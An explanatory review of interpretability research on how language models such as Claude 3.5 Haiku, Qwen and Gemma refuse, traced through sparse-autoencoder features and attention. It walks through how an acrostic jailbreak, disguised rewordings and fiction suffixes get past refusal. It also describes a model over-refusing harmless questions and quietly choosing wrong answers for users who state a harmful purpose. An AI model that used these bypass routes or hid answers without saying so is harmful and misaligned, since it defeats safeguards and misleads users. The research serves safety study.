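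To demonstrate the problem, Chen and Lindsey wrote short prompts and measured the activity of one of the features they had grouped under "bomb". The percentages are relative to the feature's activity on the strongest public example.

| Prompt | Activity of the feature |
|---|---|
| A username that contains the letters "bomb" | 114.9% |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
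| Programming code that defines a class called "Bomb" | 90.2% |
| A request for how to make a bomb | 89.3% |

This feature responds at least as strongly to a username as to bomb-making, although the public examples alone would suggest that it is about making bombs.

A harmful-request feature was harder to characterize. No short prompt activated it as strongly as the top public examples did, but several matched a short question about making a bomb, which reached 78.8%. A question about the contents of a notorious book of bomb-making instructions reached 78.2%. That question doesn't ask for instructions, so the feature seems to respond to more than strictly dangerous requests.

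Templeton and colleagues found that feature labels tend to fit less well at weak activations. The bomb feature shows that strong activations can also be misleading if the example texts lack variety. This could change the conclusion about a refusal. With the narrower labels, the spelled-out graph would have appeared to contain the usual path through "making a bomb", and researchers would have had no reason to try the word "detect". The finding that the model refuses harmless questions doesn't depend on any label, so it would hold even if Anthropic's own labels were also wrong.

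### Refusing because the answer is unknown

Models also decline harmless questions that they can't answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays. Claude apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. When they gave the model similar text without the chat format, it guessed pickleball. The apology also begins with "I", but the path to it differs from the path in the harmful cases.

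In the Batkin graph, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. In other contexts, these "can't answer" features fire when an assistant questions the premise of a question or says that it lacks information. Their main input comes from features that are active on any chat prompt, so the "can't answer" features appear to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names increase their activity.

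The model can answer only if something inhibits the default "can't answer" features. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan himself, known people and known answers do this. The model therefore needs evidence of knowledge to answer a factual question, but evidence of harm to refuse a harmful request.

An invented example shows how this arrangement can go wrong. Suppose the chat format adds 3 to the "can't answer" features, an unfamiliar name adds 1, and a fully familiar name subtracts 5. The features are active when the total is above zero.

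| Name | Calculation | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 3 + 1 | 4 | Refusal |
| Fully familiar | 3 − 5 | −2 | Answer |
| 70% as familiar | 3 − 3.5 | −0.5 | Answer |

In the last row, the model recognizes the name well enough to switch off the default without necessarily knowing the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found what looks like a real case of this. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to name a paper. Asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Claude said it couldn't name a paper with confidence, but amplifying the known-answer features made it invent one.

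Lindsey and colleagues tested each group of features on the two sports questions. The table shows the most likely first words of the reply and their reported probabilities.

| Person | Features changed | Most likely first words |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" turned down | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" turned down | "Chess" (88%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" turned up | "Chess" (51%), "Tennis" (14%) |
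| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" turned up | "I" (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" turned down | Words such as "Hypothetical" (91%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" turned up | "Basketball" (99%) |

Most of the results agree with the graph, but the last row does not. If the unfamiliar-name features promote "can't answer", turning them up should have pushed the model toward a refusal. Instead it kept answering until the steering broke it, possibly because the known-answer features stayed at about full strength throughout and continued to inhibit the refusal.

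The interventions were also very strong, at 5 to 20 times the features' highest activity on the two original prompts. A feature that can produce a refusal when amplified 20 times may contribute little at its usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

### A feature that writes the opening word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines refusals from ignorance in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model. Out of 784 factual questions, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. Nearly all the refusals opened with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff that began with "As of".

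Kazei used an SAE with 32,768 features to break down the direction that separates the refusals from the wrong answers. Kazei then ranked the features in three ways by how closely each was related to this direction or to refusal. Only one feature was in the top eight of all three rankings, and the words it promotes most are versions of "as". Kazei added this feature's direction to the model's activations once, at the last token of the prompt, on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the addition was strong enough, the most likely first word became a refusal opener in all 30 cases.

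Only about a third of the complete replies were refusals. In the others, the model began as if to refuse but then gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its internal state, produced refusals at about the same rate. The simplest explanation is that the feature affects the reply only by determining the first word, and the model then continues from that word as it would from any other.

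The first word of a response is a better proxy for the model's decision to refuse or answer the more it limits what the model can say next. "I cannot" leaves little room for an answer, but "As of" can begin either a refusal or a factual answer.

The study also describes another feature that predicts refusals without causing their wording. This feature, which represents apologies, fired on 97% of the refusals, but adding its direction never made the model open with an apology.

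Kazei's SAE was trained on the base version of Qwen, not the chat version under study, and it captured only about half of the variance in the chat model's activations. The feature may therefore not be specific to refusal. It also fired on 49% of the wrong answers, and "as of" is a common phrase in ordinary text, so the base model probably had a use for such a feature before it learned to refuse. Fine-tuning could have reused an existing feature for refusals.

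Unlike Claude, Qwen seems to answer by default. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff. It answered every obscure question about earlier events and got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei found no feature that marked wrong answers in general, and concludes that Qwen answers unless something in the question points past the cutoff. Kazei did not trace a circuit, so this conclusion rests on Qwen's behaviour and a search of one dictionary. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suspects that fine-tuning explains the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and training data.

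## A jailbreak in which the model recognizes the harm too late

Lindsey and colleagues had already traced the puzzle jailbreak that Chen and Lindsey used for comparison. The prompt combines an acrostic whose initials spell "bomb" with a request for instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the word, restates the request and gives one sentence of instructions. It then begins a new sentence with "However" and refuses to go into detail.

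Because the reply shifts from complying to refusing, Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for several of its words. The graphs suggest that Claude's harmful-request features stay nearly inactive until the reply restates the request, and that the refusal is then usually delayed again until the end of the sentence. The model "recognizes" the harm late only in the sense that these features become active late.

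The second delay resembles the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied, in which a model represented the harm without refusing.

### Writing the word without representing it

The graph for the first word, "BOMB", suggests that the model did not work out the answer before writing it. Features for the first word of the acrostic combine with features for taking initials to promote outputs that begin with B. Other groups of features handle the remaining letters in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues found no point in the graph where the model combines the letters into the concept of a bomb. Each group raises the logits of outputs that fit its letter, and the model writes "BOMB" because it fits the letters best.

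As an invented example, suppose each group adds 2 to the logit of every output with the right letter in the right place.

| Possible output | B first | O second | M third | B last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOMB | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| TOMB | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| BOOM | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The logit for "BOMB" is 2 higher than the logit for "TOMB", which makes "BOMB" about 7 times as likely. The calculation doesn't use the word's meaning, so it contains nothing that a harm feature would respond to.

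The real graph is less tidy, because the features for the final B made no positive contribution to the output. Claude's mistakes are consistent with this. It almost always got the first three letters right but then had roughly a 10% chance of going wrong, with outputs such as "BOMH". If Claude had already identified the word, it should have had little trouble with the last letter.

Lindsey and colleagues report no steering experiment on this step, so the evidence for it is the graph and the misspellings. The concept of a bomb could be hidden in the error nodes. But we would expect a bomb feature to promote the word "bomb" and therefore have a path to this output, so its absence from the graph is more informative than a missing feature usually is.

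The researchers also looked for signs of harm earlier in the text. On ordinary harmful requests, Claude's harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks just before the reply. Here, two features that seem related to harm or refusal reached only about 2% of their strength on the baseline, the direct question about making a bomb, around that point. A less specific feature that is often related to refusal reached 30%. Another feature, whose strongest examples are about making weapons, fired on the request to make something, but it also responds weakly to making other things. Claude therefore had faint evidence of harm before it began to write, though apparently far too little to make it refuse.

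### The word alone is not enough

Once Claude has written the word, it processes that word as input, like the words of the prompt. Features for bombs and explosives then activate, but Claude still doesn't refuse. It continues with "To make a bomb," and the graphs for these words show mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path toward a refusal. Features that represent a request for instructions activate features for giving instructions, which promote "To".

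Because the graphs leave out inactive features, Lindsey and colleagues checked separately which features were active on the word itself. They found two plausible candidates related to harm or refusal, at about 30% and 10% of their highest baseline strength. The bomb-making features, which had led the model to refuse the direct question, were not yet active.

The researchers hypothesize that Claude represents both a bomb and a request for instructions but fails to combine them. In the direct question, "make" and "bomb" appear in one short sentence. In the jailbreak, the request is in the prompt and "bomb" is in the reply, so attention has to carry information from one to the other. Both pieces of information are available once Claude has written "bomb", but attention hasn't yet brought them together.

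Because features have thresholds, even a partial failure of attention could keep a feature completely off. Suppose a bomb-making feature has a threshold of 5 and receives 3 from "bomb" and 3 from the request to make something. The total is 6, so the feature switches on. If attention delivers only a third of the signal from the request, the total is 3 + 1 = 4 and the feature stays off.

To test the hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues increased the activation of one of the bomb-making features on the first word of the reply. For comparison, they did the same with features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. The table shows how active the harmful-request features became, relative to their activity on the direct question, and which words were then most likely to come next.

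| Feature turned up | Harmful-request features | Most likely next words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | "To" (87%), "Here" (8%) |
| Bomb-making | 70% | "I" (85%) |
| General bomb feature | 22% | "To" (37%), "Here" (32%), "I" (6%) |

When the researchers turned up the bomb-making feature, Claude refused immediately. Turning up the general bomb features raised the chance of a refusal from almost nothing to 6%, but no strength they tried made refusal the most likely outcome. In one of these refusals, Claude began to restate the request and then refused within the same sentence.

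The researchers steered the general feature harder than the bomb-making one, relative to natural activity, but it still had less effect, so it's unlikely that just any strong push toward the subject of bombs would have been enough. This also shows a limit of the threshold example, in which a large enough signal from "bomb" could make up for a missing request. Either Claude needs a separate contribution from the request, or the general features the researchers steered aren't the ones that feed the bomb-making features.

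The experiment shows that a bomb-making feature can cause a refusal at this point. It is less certain that the feature's absence explains why Claude didn't refuse, because the researchers set the feature to ten times the strength it reaches later in the reply, far outside its normal range here.

They also don't report steering with a harm feature unrelated to bombs. Lee and colleagues made Gemma refuse innocent requests by adding features for scams or infectious disease, so an unrelated harm feature might have worked here too. In that case, the model would have lacked a strong enough sign of any harm, rather than the specific link between "make" and "bomb".

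The role of attention is also partly an inference. Steering the feature produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change, so attention clearly matters. But they did not identify which parts of attention failed to combine the request with the word.

Claude refused the request with the word spelled out in separate letters, although its graph contained no features specific to making bombs. In their note for Anthropic, Chen and Lindsey acknowledge that this seems to contradict the explanation of the jailbreak. The two results are compatible if harmful-request features can be activated in several ways. The acrostic may not activate them at all, while the spelled-out letters may activate them in a way that doesn't depend on the verb. If so, combining "make" and "bomb" can lead to a refusal but isn't required for one.

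### Recognizing the harm and continuing anyway

The bomb-making features finally became active when Claude restated the request. On the word "bomb" in Claude's sentence, both features that had been active in the direct question reached roughly 80% of their baseline strength. The graph for the next word contains a path from these features through harmful-request and refusal features to "I".

The graph also contains a competing path from the request for instructions to a reply that gives them. That reply was much more likely than a refusal, with "I" having a probability of only about 5%. Claude refused the direct question with similar activity in the same features, so whether it refuses depends on both the strength of those features and what the rest of the text makes likely.

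The 5% covers only a refusal that starts with the very next word. In about 30% of completions after the following word, a verb, Claude backed out within the same sentence, for example by mentioning something vague and adding that it would not give specifics. The probability of that verb isn't reported, but if it were 90%, the chance of a refusal by one of these two routes would be

$$0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.30 = 0.32$$

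On that assumption, Claude was still fairly likely to stop before it had given any details, but much less likely to once it had named a specific ingredient. Lindsey and colleagues examined each plausible alternative at each later position and found that Claude was very likely to go on listing ingredients until the end of the sentence or clause. The probabilities they report for the next step in the list are above 99%.

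They attribute the delayed refusal to grammar and self-consistency, which both favor continuing the instructions until the sentence ends. Grammar restricts how an unfinished sentence can continue, but a new sentence can begin in almost any way. Self-consistency would favor further instructions even in a new sentence, because the reply has already begun to comply. Claude refused as soon as the sentence ended, so grammar explains the timing better.

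The probabilities are weaker evidence about the middle of the sentence. The ingredients often appear together in text, so Claude may have continued the list partly because it had memorized it. To test whether grammar or memorization matters more, one could compare the list with an equally unfinished sentence whose next words are hard to predict. Claude should rarely refuse in either case if grammar is the main cause, but should refuse more often in the less predictable sentence if memorization matters more.

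Safety training may also help explain why Claude carried on if, as Qi and colleagues' results suggest, it mainly affects the first few tokens of a harmful answer. But Claude stopped after a full sentence, so its training must have had some effect beyond the opening words.

Chen and Lindsey point out that grammar can also keep a refusal going. With the spelled-out request, Claude's opening words led it to refuse something the user hadn't asked for.

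### What changes at the end of the sentence

The graph for "However" suggests that the refusal finally begins when harmful-request features combine with "new sentence" features, which fire on periods and similar tokens, to promote words such as "However" and "But". The harmful-request features are activated by bomb-making features on Claude's own words. A competing group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I", which would start a more direct refusal.

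If the graph is complete, removing the new-sentence features should make "However" less likely but leave the push toward "I" in place. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting the new-sentence features to zero, once with attention patterns frozen at their original values, as the graph assumes, and once with attention free to respond to the change.

| New-sentence features | Attention | Most likely next words | Reply |
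|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | "However" (59%), "I" (12%), "But" (12%) | Refusal |
| Set to zero | Frozen | "I" (81%), "However" (7%) | More direct refusal |
| Set to zero | Free to change | A word that continues the instructions (98%) | Further compliance |

When these features are ablated with attention frozen, the result matches the graph. "However" becomes unlikely and Claude refuses directly, so the features seem to affect only the wording of the refusal. When attention is allowed to change, the same ablation leads Claude not to refuse at all, which suggests that the refusal itself depends on these features.

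As a simplified example, suppose the position after the period draws on two earlier parts of the text. The restated request pushes toward refusal with a strength of 10, and the list of instructions pushes toward continuing with a strength of 6. Attention determines how much of each signal reaches that position.

| Condition | Attention to request | Attention to instructions | Push to refuse | Push to continue |
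|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features on | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Features off, attention frozen | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Features off, attention free | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

In this example, the new-sentence features matter because they direct attention to the request. Freezing attention keeps it on the request even after the features are removed, so the model still refuses. The numbers and the two sources are invented, and Lindsey and colleagues did not establish which earlier positions Claude draws on.

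The result with attention free to change better reflects what the features do in Claude, since attention normally responds to changes in features. The researchers conclude that these features enable the refusal mainly through a mechanism that is missing from their graph and seems to involve attention patterns.

This experiment is less artificial than many of the others because it sets the features to zero instead of pushing them far above or below their usual range. But its effect may not be specific to refusal. When attention was not held fixed, Claude continued after the period with a lowercase word, as if the sentence had not ended. The ablation may have removed Claude's representation of the sentence boundary, and the refusal along with it. That would support the idea that the refusal does not come until a new sentence begins, but it would also mean that the new-sentence features have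 no special connection to harm.

One could check this by running the same ablation on harmless text that normally changes direction at a period, such as a review that turns from praise to criticism. If the model continued the praise instead, the features would be marking points where text can change direction in general, including toward a refusal.

### How far the case generalizes

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that they show a mechanism operating in particular contexts but not how common it is. They expect different jailbreaks to work through different mechanisms. The model they studied was released in October 2024 and answered this prompt without a written chain of thought.

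Even a small change to the prompt can change when Claude refuses. Replacing one word of the acrostic with another that had the same initial made Claude highly likely to refuse just after restating the request. It still seems to have recognized the harm only at that point, but it no longer finished the sentence before refusing. Late recognition may therefore be more stable across prompts than the delay in refusing, at least for this kind of puzzle. The low probability of refusing mid-sentence in the original case appears to depend on details of the wording that the graph doesn't explain.

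Other models also refuse late. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2025) report that several open models sometimes produced harmful text and refused only after completing it. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that sentence coherence favors continuing over stopping. These results make it less likely that the tendency to finish a sentence before refusing is unique to Claude. They don't show that the models recognized the harm late, since a model may represent the harm from the start and still finish the sentence.

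Both studies analyze individual neurons, not sparse features. No one seems to have published a feature-level trace of late recognition in any other model, so the evidence for this part of the explanation still comes from one prompt and its close variants.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction in activation space from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other, dissimilar classes less effective. They suggest that different jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism. But jailbreaks could share a final effect, such as weaker refusal, and reach it by different steps. One might keep the model from recognizing the harm while another keeps it from refusing once it has recognized the harm, and the same direction could counteract both.

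Reasoning models may behave differently on this kind of puzzle. If such a model solves the acrostic in its chain of thought, it will write the dangerous word before the reply begins, so its harmful-request features could become active early enough for it to refuse from the first word. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that reasoning models make part of the decision to refuse during their written reasoning, which fits this possibility, but they did not trace features. A model could also fail to connect the word with the request while reasoning.

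Researchers could test for late recognition in an open chat model with available transcoders, such as Gemma-3. They would give the model many harmful requests whose subject it has to work out, and measure the harmful-request features at each token of the prompt and reply. If late recognition is common, these features should stay weak until the model writes out the subject or restates the request. If they are already strong at the end of the prompt and the model complies anyway, the failure lies between recognizing the harm and refusing.

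The difference would matter for monitoring, because in the Claude case a system that checked only the features active on the prompt would have found very little. The bomb-making features became strongly active on Claude's words just before it began to give instructions, so a system that also checked the reply could in principle have stopped it before the instructions began.

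## Refusal features that act through attention

Ablating the new-sentence features stopped Claude's late refusal only when the attention patterns could change in response, so a refusal can depend on where the model attends. Standard attribution graphs can't explain this because they freeze the attention patterns. In 2025, Anthropic researchers developed a way to trace attention patterns back to features and used it to study a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who state a harmful purpose.

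### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head computes two vectors, a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query and an earlier token's key is the attention score between the two tokens. The head uses softmax to convert a query's scores into shares that add up to 1, then copies information from each token in proportion to its share.

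The query and the key are both linear functions of the residual stream. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the querying token and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the token it may attend to, the score is

$$s = x_q^{\top} W x_k$$

where $W$ is a matrix specific to the head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace both vectors with an SAE's sum of features, bias and error. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

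$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\, w_{ij} + \text{(bias and error terms)}, \qquad w_{ij} = d_i^{\top} W d_j$$

A pair with a positive weight $w_{ij}$ increases attention to the token, and a pair with a negative weight reduces it.

One example from Kamath and colleagues is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. An ordinary attribution graph showed only that Claude copied the letter "B" from the correct option, not why it attended to that option. The researchers found a small set of heads responsible for the copying. In these heads, a query feature for needing to give a multiple-choice answer interacts positively with a key feature for correct answers. Steering the correct-answer features down on the correct option and up on a wrong one changed Claude's choice, which confirmed their role.

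As an invented example, suppose the need-answer feature has a strength of 2 on the final token. The correct-answer feature has a strength of 3 on the right option and 1 on the wrong one, and the weight between the two features is 0.5. The scores are then

$$s_{\text{right}} = 2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3, \qquad s_{\text{wrong}} = 2 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 1$$

If the head attends only to these two options, the right one gets $e^3/(e^3 + e^1)$, or about 88% of the attention.

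Only the difference between the scores matters, so a head may attend to one option because something lowered the score of the other. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot automatically pick out the important inhibitory effects, so researchers have to look for them by hand.

The weights predict how features affect attention when real models run. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights to find features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B that should focus a token's attention on a few targets. In at least 93% of cases in each layer they tested, removing such a feature changed the attention pattern more than removing a comparable feature did. None of these tests involved refusal.

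### Wrong answers after a harmful statement

Purvi Goel, Wes Gurnee, Rowan Wang and Joshua Batson applied the method to refusal features in a preliminary lab note that Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Claude answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

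Claude still answered these questions with a letter, but often the wrong one, so a user who didn't know the answer would have no sign that Claude was withholding it. Checking the first word of the reply, the usual proxy for refusal, would also miss this behaviour.

An accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing would produce, whereas a model that always withheld the right answer would score close to zero. The statement may lead Claude to avoid the right answer on some questions, or it may just disrupt the choice between the options. Swapping the order of the options would help distinguish the two, because if Claude is avoiding the right answer to a question, it should choose the same wrong option in both orders.

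### Where the right answer gets lost

Goel and colleagues considered three explanations. The harmful statement might change which answer Claude represents as correct. Claude might select the right answer, but a later step might replace it. Or attention might fail to retrieve the right answer.

A test of the first explanation used the correct-answer feature as a proxy for what Claude represents as true. After a harmful statement, this feature was less active on the right option than before, but in 93% of cases it was still more active there than on the wrong one. The remaining 7% is about 9 questions, and Claude got 67 wrong, so the first explanation doesn't account for most of the errors.

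This test is only as reliable as the proxy. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that correct answer features can't be the only way models answer these questions. When the options come before the question, a model can't tell which option is correct as it reads them, because information only flows forward through the text. Yet some Llama 3 models answered well in both orders, and nearly the same attention heads contributed most to the answer in both cases.

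The objection is weaker for Claude, because steering the correct-answer features changed the answer. The post's author also accepts that models may use such a feature in some cases, and that a list of heads describes the mechanism incompletely. But Claude may have other representations of the right answer that Goel and colleagues did not measure.

Goel and colleagues call the heads that normally copy the answer "answer selection heads". After a harmful statement, these heads no longer reliably attended more to the right option. They gave the two options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one, and so frequently copied the wrong letter. This rules out a later step replacing the answer as the main cause of the error, because the heads would then still have attended mostly to the right option.

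The positive interaction between the need-answer and correct-answer features was still present in the attention scores, but a negative interaction now counteracted it. Query features related to refusal lowered the attention scores of tokens where harm-detection features were active.

### The "refuse and redirect" feature

One refusal feature had especially strong negative interactions in the answer selection heads. In ordinary conversations, it fires when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so Goel and colleagues call it "refuse and redirect". The label fits the multiple-choice case fairly well, since the wrong option is the only alternative Claude can offer if it has to choose a letter.

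Steering this feature negatively raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93% and shifted attention back toward the right option. Changing only the feature's contribution to the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This narrower test is better evidence for the proposed mechanism because it leaves the feature's other routes to the output unchanged. However, negative steering can exaggerate a feature's normal role.

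The 7% of questions that Claude still got wrong could be the same 7% on which the correct-answer feature was more active on the wrong option. Restoring normal attention should not help with those questions, because the heads would then fetch the option on which the feature is more active. Finding that the two groups match would support the explanation, and comparing them would take no new experiments.

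Goel and colleagues found almost no interaction between the refuse-and-redirect feature and the correct-answer features, though a negative interaction might have explained how refuse-and-redirect works. They judged the size of an interaction by comparing its weight with the weights between 1,000 random pairs of features in a typical answer selection head. The weight between refuse-and-redirect and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of these pairs.

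If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one random pair in 3,000 would be at least this far below the average. As with virtual weights, an extreme value is weak evidence by itself, but both features are active on these prompts and steering them changes the model's answer.

### Why suppressing harm detection didn't work

If the explanation is correct, researchers could also restore the right answer by making the right option look less harmful to the model or the wrong option look more harmful, but only the second method worked reliably.

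Extending the earlier example shows why this is surprising. Suppose that after a harmful statement, the correct-answer feature falls to 2 on the right option and stays at 1 on the wrong one. The refuse-and-redirect feature has a strength of 2 on the final token, and harm detection has a strength of 3 on the right option and 1 on the wrong one. The weight between these two features is −0.5. The scores become

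$$s_{\text{right}} = 2 \times 2 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = -1$$
$$s_{\text{wrong}} = 2 \times 1 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0$$

The right option now gets only 27% of the attention. The table compares what each intervention would do in this example with what happened in Claude.

| Intervention | Example: score of right option | Example: score of wrong option | Example: attention to right option | Claude's accuracy |
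|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | 27% | 48.1% |
| Suppress refuse-and-redirect (to 0 in the example) | 2 | 1 | 73% | 93% |
| Suppress harm detection on the right option (to 0) | 2 | 0 | 88% | Not consistently restored |
| Raise harm detection on the wrong option (to 5) | −1 | −4 | 95% | 81% |

The example assumes, plausibly, that harm detection is stronger on the correct option, since that option contains the information the user could misuse. The explanation depends on something like this assumption, because equal harm detection on both options would lower both scores equally and leave the attention pattern unchanged. Suppressing harm detection on the correct option should therefore restore accuracy, and its failure to do so is a problem for the simple version of the explanation.

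Goel and colleagues suggest that several features may represent the harm. In the example, the strength of 3 on the right option could come from three features of strength 1 each. Suppressing one of them would raise the right option's score only to 0, the same as the wrong option's, so the head would split its attention evenly. Raising a single harm feature on the wrong option could still drive attention away from it. Redundant features also made refusals in Llama and Gemma hard to prevent.

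They also suggest that Claude may assess harm over many layers before the result reaches the refuse-and-redirect feature. Consistent with this, the successful harm-detection intervention required steering more and earlier layers than suppressing refuse-and-redirect did.

With only two options, anything that drives attention away from the wrong one will tend to favour the right one, so the 81% result shows that harm-detection features can repel attention, but not that they normally do. Steering an unrelated feature on the wrong option equally hard would be a useful comparison.

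Part of the mechanism may also lie outside the dictionary. Goel and colleagues found that the error terms interact with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways they have not fully characterized. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could be used to look for the missing part without a dictionary. The method compares how queries and keys interact when a chosen property is present and when it is absent, and shows how much of each attention score remains unexplained. The researcher has to pick the property in advance, but harm would be an obvious candidate here.

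### Beyond multiple choice

Answer selection heads probably do more than answer multiple-choice questions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one such head on a broad range of text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. When the model is about to repeat content it has marked as relevant, the head seems to find that content and copy it. Luger and colleagues checked only a handful of examples in detail and say they don't yet have a precise description of what the head does.

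If they are right, a refusal feature that interferes with this head could keep relevant information out of many kinds of reply. Goel and colleagues found early signs of this. In the same heads, the refuse-and-redirect feature also interacts negatively with a feature for users listing medical symptoms. Claude typically declines to diagnose these users, tells them to see a doctor, and by default pays little attention to the symptoms. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Claude offered a template for a legitimate one.

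A result from open models seems to suggest that attention patterns matter much less. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal up and down in three chat models while holding every attention score at its unsteered value. Fixing the scores made steering only 8.83% less effective on average, while preventing steering from changing the information that heads copy made it 64% less effective.

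The two findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues added the same vector at every token. The refusal signal was therefore already present at each position, and little of it had to come through attention from elsewhere in the text. Adding a vector to every key also raises all the scores for a given query by roughly the same amount, which leaves the softmax output nearly unchanged. In the multiple-choice case, attention shifts because the harm-detection features differ between the options. Experiments with artificial steering may therefore underestimate how much natural refusals depend on attention patterns.

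### Where the behaviour came from

The base model still answered all 129 questions correctly after the harmful statements, so later training must have contributed to the behaviour. Goel and colleagues don't know whether that training created the interaction between refusal and harm detection or taught the model to use an existing interaction in new situations. They also don't know whether particular training examples were responsible.

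The base model's accuracy can't show whether training created the interaction between the two features, because the interaction has no effect unless the refuse-and-redirect feature is active. A better test would be to compute the weight between the features in the base model's attention heads. If the weight is already strongly negative, training probably only taught the model when to activate the refusal feature. If it is close to zero, training probably created the interaction, though the weight could also be close to zero because the base model represents harm or refusal along different directions.

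## What jailbreaks do to these features across many prompts

The puzzle that hid the word "bomb" got past Claude because the harmful-request features stayed nearly inactive until the reply had restated the request. Other jailbreaks may leave those features active but keep them from activating the refusal features. Or both sets of features could stay active while something else in the prompt outweighs them, as happened in the middle of Claude's sentence. In principle, researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring feature activity.

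| What the jailbreak does | Harm features | Refusal features |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the harm | Weak | Weak |
| Suppresses refusal | Strong | Weak |
| Outweighs or bypasses refusal | Strong | Strong |

Researchers have now made such measurements on many prompts, and they disagree about which case is typical.

### Disguised requests and their plain versions

A feature's activity on a jailbreak is weak or strong only relative to its activity on the same request asked plainly. Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that rewords such requests to look harmless. About 70% of them got past Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o then rewrote each request to make the harm explicit, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose plain version the model refused. The refusal features were those they had found in all seven categories of harm, while they chose the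 harm features separately for each prompt. For each pair, they calculated how much less active each group of features was on the disguised version, as a fraction of its activity on the plain one. A fall of 0.73 therefore means that the features were 73% less active.

| | Gemma: successful jailbreaks | Gemma: failed jailbreaks | Llama: successful jailbreaks | Llama: failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
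| Fall in refusal features | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Fall in harm features | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, successful jailbreaks weakened the refusal features much more than failed ones did. This is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the pairs. In every successful pair, the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one. Features selected for their effect on refusal should be weaker when the model doesn't refuse, however the attack prevented the refusal.

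The harm features are more informative. Llama's barely changed, which fits the second row of the first table, where the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse. Gemma's lost about half their activity, but much of that loss seems to come from the rewording itself, because they also fell by 0.30 when the jailbreak failed. The drop was 0.19 larger when the jailbreak succeeded.

Yeo and colleagues suggest that Gemma's harm features activate less because the disguised requests replace harmful verbs with milder ones, and SAE features often respond to particular words. They also found that the large differences came mainly from the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. Both can be true if those tokens carry information from the earlier words. But features active on the final tokens might represent something closer to refusal than to harm, in which case the 0.49 would overstate how well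 the disguise hid the danger.

The selection also excludes most of the requests from the averages, since Gemma refused only 38% of the plain versions and Llama only 42%. The models complied with the rest even without a disguise, so the disguise can't explain why they complied.

GPT-4o sometimes changed the request as well as its tone. In one published pair, the disguised version asks for a tool that collects videos for data analysis, while the plain version calls the collection unauthorized and illicit. Some of the fall in such a pair reflects a difference in what the user asked for.

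### Adding words after the request

Attacks that append text to a harmful request avoid this problem, because the request stays the same. For example, Yeo and colleagues tested suffixes that frame the request as fiction or satire. The full suffix lowered the refusal features by 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. For comparison, pushing the harm features to negative values lowered the refusal features by 0.50 in Gemma and 0.49 in Llama.

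Because the model processes text from left to right, the suffix can't change the strength of harm features that fire on the request's own words. It can only act at later tokens, either by adding something that counts against refusal or by changing how much information from the request reaches those tokens. This kind of attack therefore can't hide the harm the way the acrostic did.

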